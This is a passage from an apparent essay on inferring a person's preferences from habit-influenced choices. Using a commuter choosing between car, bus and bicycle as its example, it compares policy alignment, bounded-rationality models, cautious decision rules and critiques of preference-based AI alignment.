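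Wei Dai asked whether probabilities measure how real each possible world is or how much a person cares about it. Demski replied that people confused about this should expect philosophical arguments to change their minds, so an assistant that followed their beliefs would take such arguments into account and might search for more. But Demski accepts policy alignment only to the extent that he accepts updateless decision theory, which is "not entirely".

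The commenter who noticed the similarity to bounded rationality preferred a compromise in which the assistant maximises the person's utility under its own beliefs, but asks whenever the result differs too much from what the person would choose. This seems the most sensible rule for a commute, where asking takes a few seconds. It doesn't settle what to do about the untested plan, where there may be no time to ask.

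### Whether the same escape works for habit

Policy alignment avoids the ambiguity about beliefs because it uses only the person's ranking of news. In the bounded model, the exact counterpart is to maximise the person's free energy. An assistant could do this without separating habit from preference, because offsetting changes to the two leave the free energy of every choice distribution unchanged. But the person's own choice distribution already maximises that free energy, so the assistant would only imitate the person.

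*Inverse Decision Modeling* calls a model "descriptive" if it captures behaviour as it is and "normative" if it specifies optimal behaviour. An assistant that uses a descriptive model of the commuter would book parking on 60% of days, a bus ticket on 30%, and nothing on the 10% when they cycle. The commuter would do as well as before without having to think about it.

The assistant would also copy the commuter's limits. It would never suggest an option that the commuter's prior rules out, such as the park route that the highway walker never thinks of. It would keep booking the car as often as before, even if the habit dates from school runs that ended years ago.

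To do better than copying the commuter's record, the assistant could choose as the commuter would with more time to think. Doubling α from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability of each action by exp(U(x)) before rescaling, so the assistant has to know U separately from Q. The commuter would then drive on 78%, 60% or 17% of days, depending on which of the three priors is correct. All three priors fit the record, so the assistant can't tell from it whether to book more parking or less.

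Demski's planning example avoids this difficulty because the person states the problem. If the commuter asks for the cheapest way to reach the office by nine, the assistant can search far more timetables than the commuter could, without a theory of their habits. This works only for goals that people can write down.

Asking the commuter to approve suggestions is of limited help, because approving is also a choice, and people may lean towards familiar suggestions just as raters may lean towards long answers. However, it is easier to think carefully about one standing arrangement than about 200 separate mornings. If the commuter spends an evening deciding whether the assistant should stop booking parking, that choice has a high α, so habit will affect it less.

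### What a wrong split costs

The table shows how much utility per trip the commuter loses under each policy, compared with the best option, if α = 1 and the prior in the column heading is correct. The priors are for car, bus and bicycle.

| The assistant's policy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the car | 0 | 0 | 2.71 | 0.90 |
| Always the bus | 0.69 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
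| Always the bicycle | 1.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Copy the commuter | 0.39 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.78 |

An assistant that assumes a uniform prior, as the Boltzmann-rational rule does, will book parking every day. If the commuter has the strong driving habit in the third column, they lose 2.71 units per trip. This loss is large, since a commuter with the same preferences but no habits would cycle 15 times as often as they drove. Copying the commuter's choices would lose only 1.95 units per trip, so an assistant that tries to improve on someone's choices with the wrong prior can do worse than one that copies them.

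If the assistant can't tell which prior is correct, it can weight each one by its probability. The middle prior doesn't affect the decision, because under it the commuter is indifferent. The car is best only if the uniform prior is more than 2.3 times as probable as the strong-habit prior. The bus is best if the uniform prior is between 1 and 2.3 times as probable, and the bicycle is best if the strong-habit prior is more probable.

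When all three priors are equally probable, the bus and the bicycle have the same average loss, 0.60. Learning the correct prior would remove this loss, so it is worth 0.60 per trip. An assistant that will book travel for years should therefore be willing to spend a few weeks comparing ordinary mornings with carefully planned ones before changing anything.

These averages depend on the observer's starting probabilities, which the commuter's ordinary trips cannot correct. An assistant could instead pick the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which in the table is the bus, at 1.10. This result is odd because none of the three priors makes the bus the commuter's favourite. Adding another plausible prior to the table could also change the result.

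### Acting only where the plausible splits agree

A more cautious assistant would act only if every plausible prior supported the action. After one ordinary week it could not act, because the first and third priors rank the three options in opposite orders.

More data can change this. Suppose that weeks of careful planning have led the observer to estimate the prior as (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), with α = 1 in ordinary weeks. Suppose also that the prior odds between any two options could be wrong by a factor of up to 4 in either direction. Each estimated difference in utility could then be wrong by log 4, or 1.39:

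| Comparison | Estimated difference | Plausible range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bicycle over car | 2.71 | 1.32 to 4.09 |
| Bus over car | 1.61 | 0.22 to 3.00 |
| Bicycle over bus | 1.10 | −0.29 to 2.48 |

The assistant can recommend leaving the car at home, because the bus and the bicycle are both better than the car throughout the range. It should let the commuter choose between them. This approach uses the whole set of plausible explanations, unlike the methods that Lazzati and Metelli criticise.

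The rule works only if the observer has already excluded most explanations. If every planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense counts as plausible, the set of explanations contains each reward along with its opposite, so no action is better than another under every reward in the set.

Leaving the choice to the commuter also has drawbacks. If they have the strong driving habit, their usual choices lose 1.95 units per trip compared with cycling every day, and they have to make the effort of deciding. An assistant that waits for certainty in effect leaves the habit in place. For a commute this is tolerable, because the commuter can change their mind tomorrow. A gentle suggestion to try the bicycle for a week would also do little harm, even if it were wrong.

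### Whether preferences are the right target

All four options assume that the commuter has a utility function, or at least choices worth copying. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health or honesty. A preference for cycling only ranks one option above another, so an assistant cannot infer from it what the commuter would want if the bicycle lane closed.

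One proposal models a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, as it might for someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the options without finding them equally good. If they found them equally good, a small bonus for moving would make them prefer to move.

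The bounded model cannot represent such a gap. If someone takes each of two options half the time, the log odds are zero, and with a uniform prior the model assigns the options equal utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found people have incomplete preferences, and they suggest replacing the single utility with a range or a list of several. An assistant that acts only where all plausible utilities agree could treat these ranges like its own uncertainty about the prior. Further observation can reduce the assistant's uncertainty, but it won't close a gap in what the commuter wants.

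The criticism has less force for the commute itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function in narrow settings where people willingly trade off their values, such as travel planning, where they weigh time against comfort. The difficulty arises when the same assistant advises the commuter on whether to take a job in another city.

They also defend one of the bounded model's main assumptions, that people make reasonable use of limited mental resources. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which a preference for simplicity could not. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought. The assumption rules out the planners that ignore or minimise reward, but it doesn't separate habit from preference, since all three of the commuter's priors describe someone with limited resources.

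A defender of value inference can answer part of the criticism by inferring the reasons as well. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, agrees that a utility function leaves out why people want things, but argues that values have a structure that makes them predictable. Nearly everyone would object to a scorpion in their bedroom, although few have ever had the chance to show it, because a scorpion threatens things they care about more basically. The value of an outcome o is

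V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much the person thinks o changes the expected value of some further outcome x.

Suppose the commuter gets no enjoyment from cycling, values good health 10 units above poor health, and thinks cycling raises their chance of good health from 0.7 to 0.8. Cycling is then worth 10 · 0.8 − 10 · 0.7 = 1. An assistant that knows all this can predict that the commuter would also value a gym near the office, and that they would lose interest in cycling if they learned that traffic fumes cancelled the benefit. An assistant that knew only that cycling has a utility of 1 could not make either prediction.

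Each such inference relies on an estimate of what the person believes. If the commuter actually cycles to save money, the assistant will recommend the gym for no good reason. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do when a belief is false, such as when someone wants to smoke because they think it is harmless. An assistant that used its own beliefs would discourage smoking, while a policy-aligned one would buy the cigarettes unless the person trusted medical evidence more than their own impression. Either assistant could start by telling the person about the risks.

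Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider serving better-informed preferences only a partial solution, because not every change in what people want comes from learning. A person may take up cycling to become someone who enjoys it, or come to like driving because it was the only option for years. The later preferences are not necessarily better informed than the earlier ones, and an assistant that books parking every day helps determine which preferences the commuter ends up with.

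They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant by standards that the people affected have agreed on, rather than to match one person's preferences. Such standards could require it to ask before changing a routine, or forbid it from encouraging people to develop tastes that are easy to satisfy. These standards would limit how the assistant uses its estimate of the commuter's utilities, but it would still need the estimate to know whether to offer a parking space or a bus ticket.
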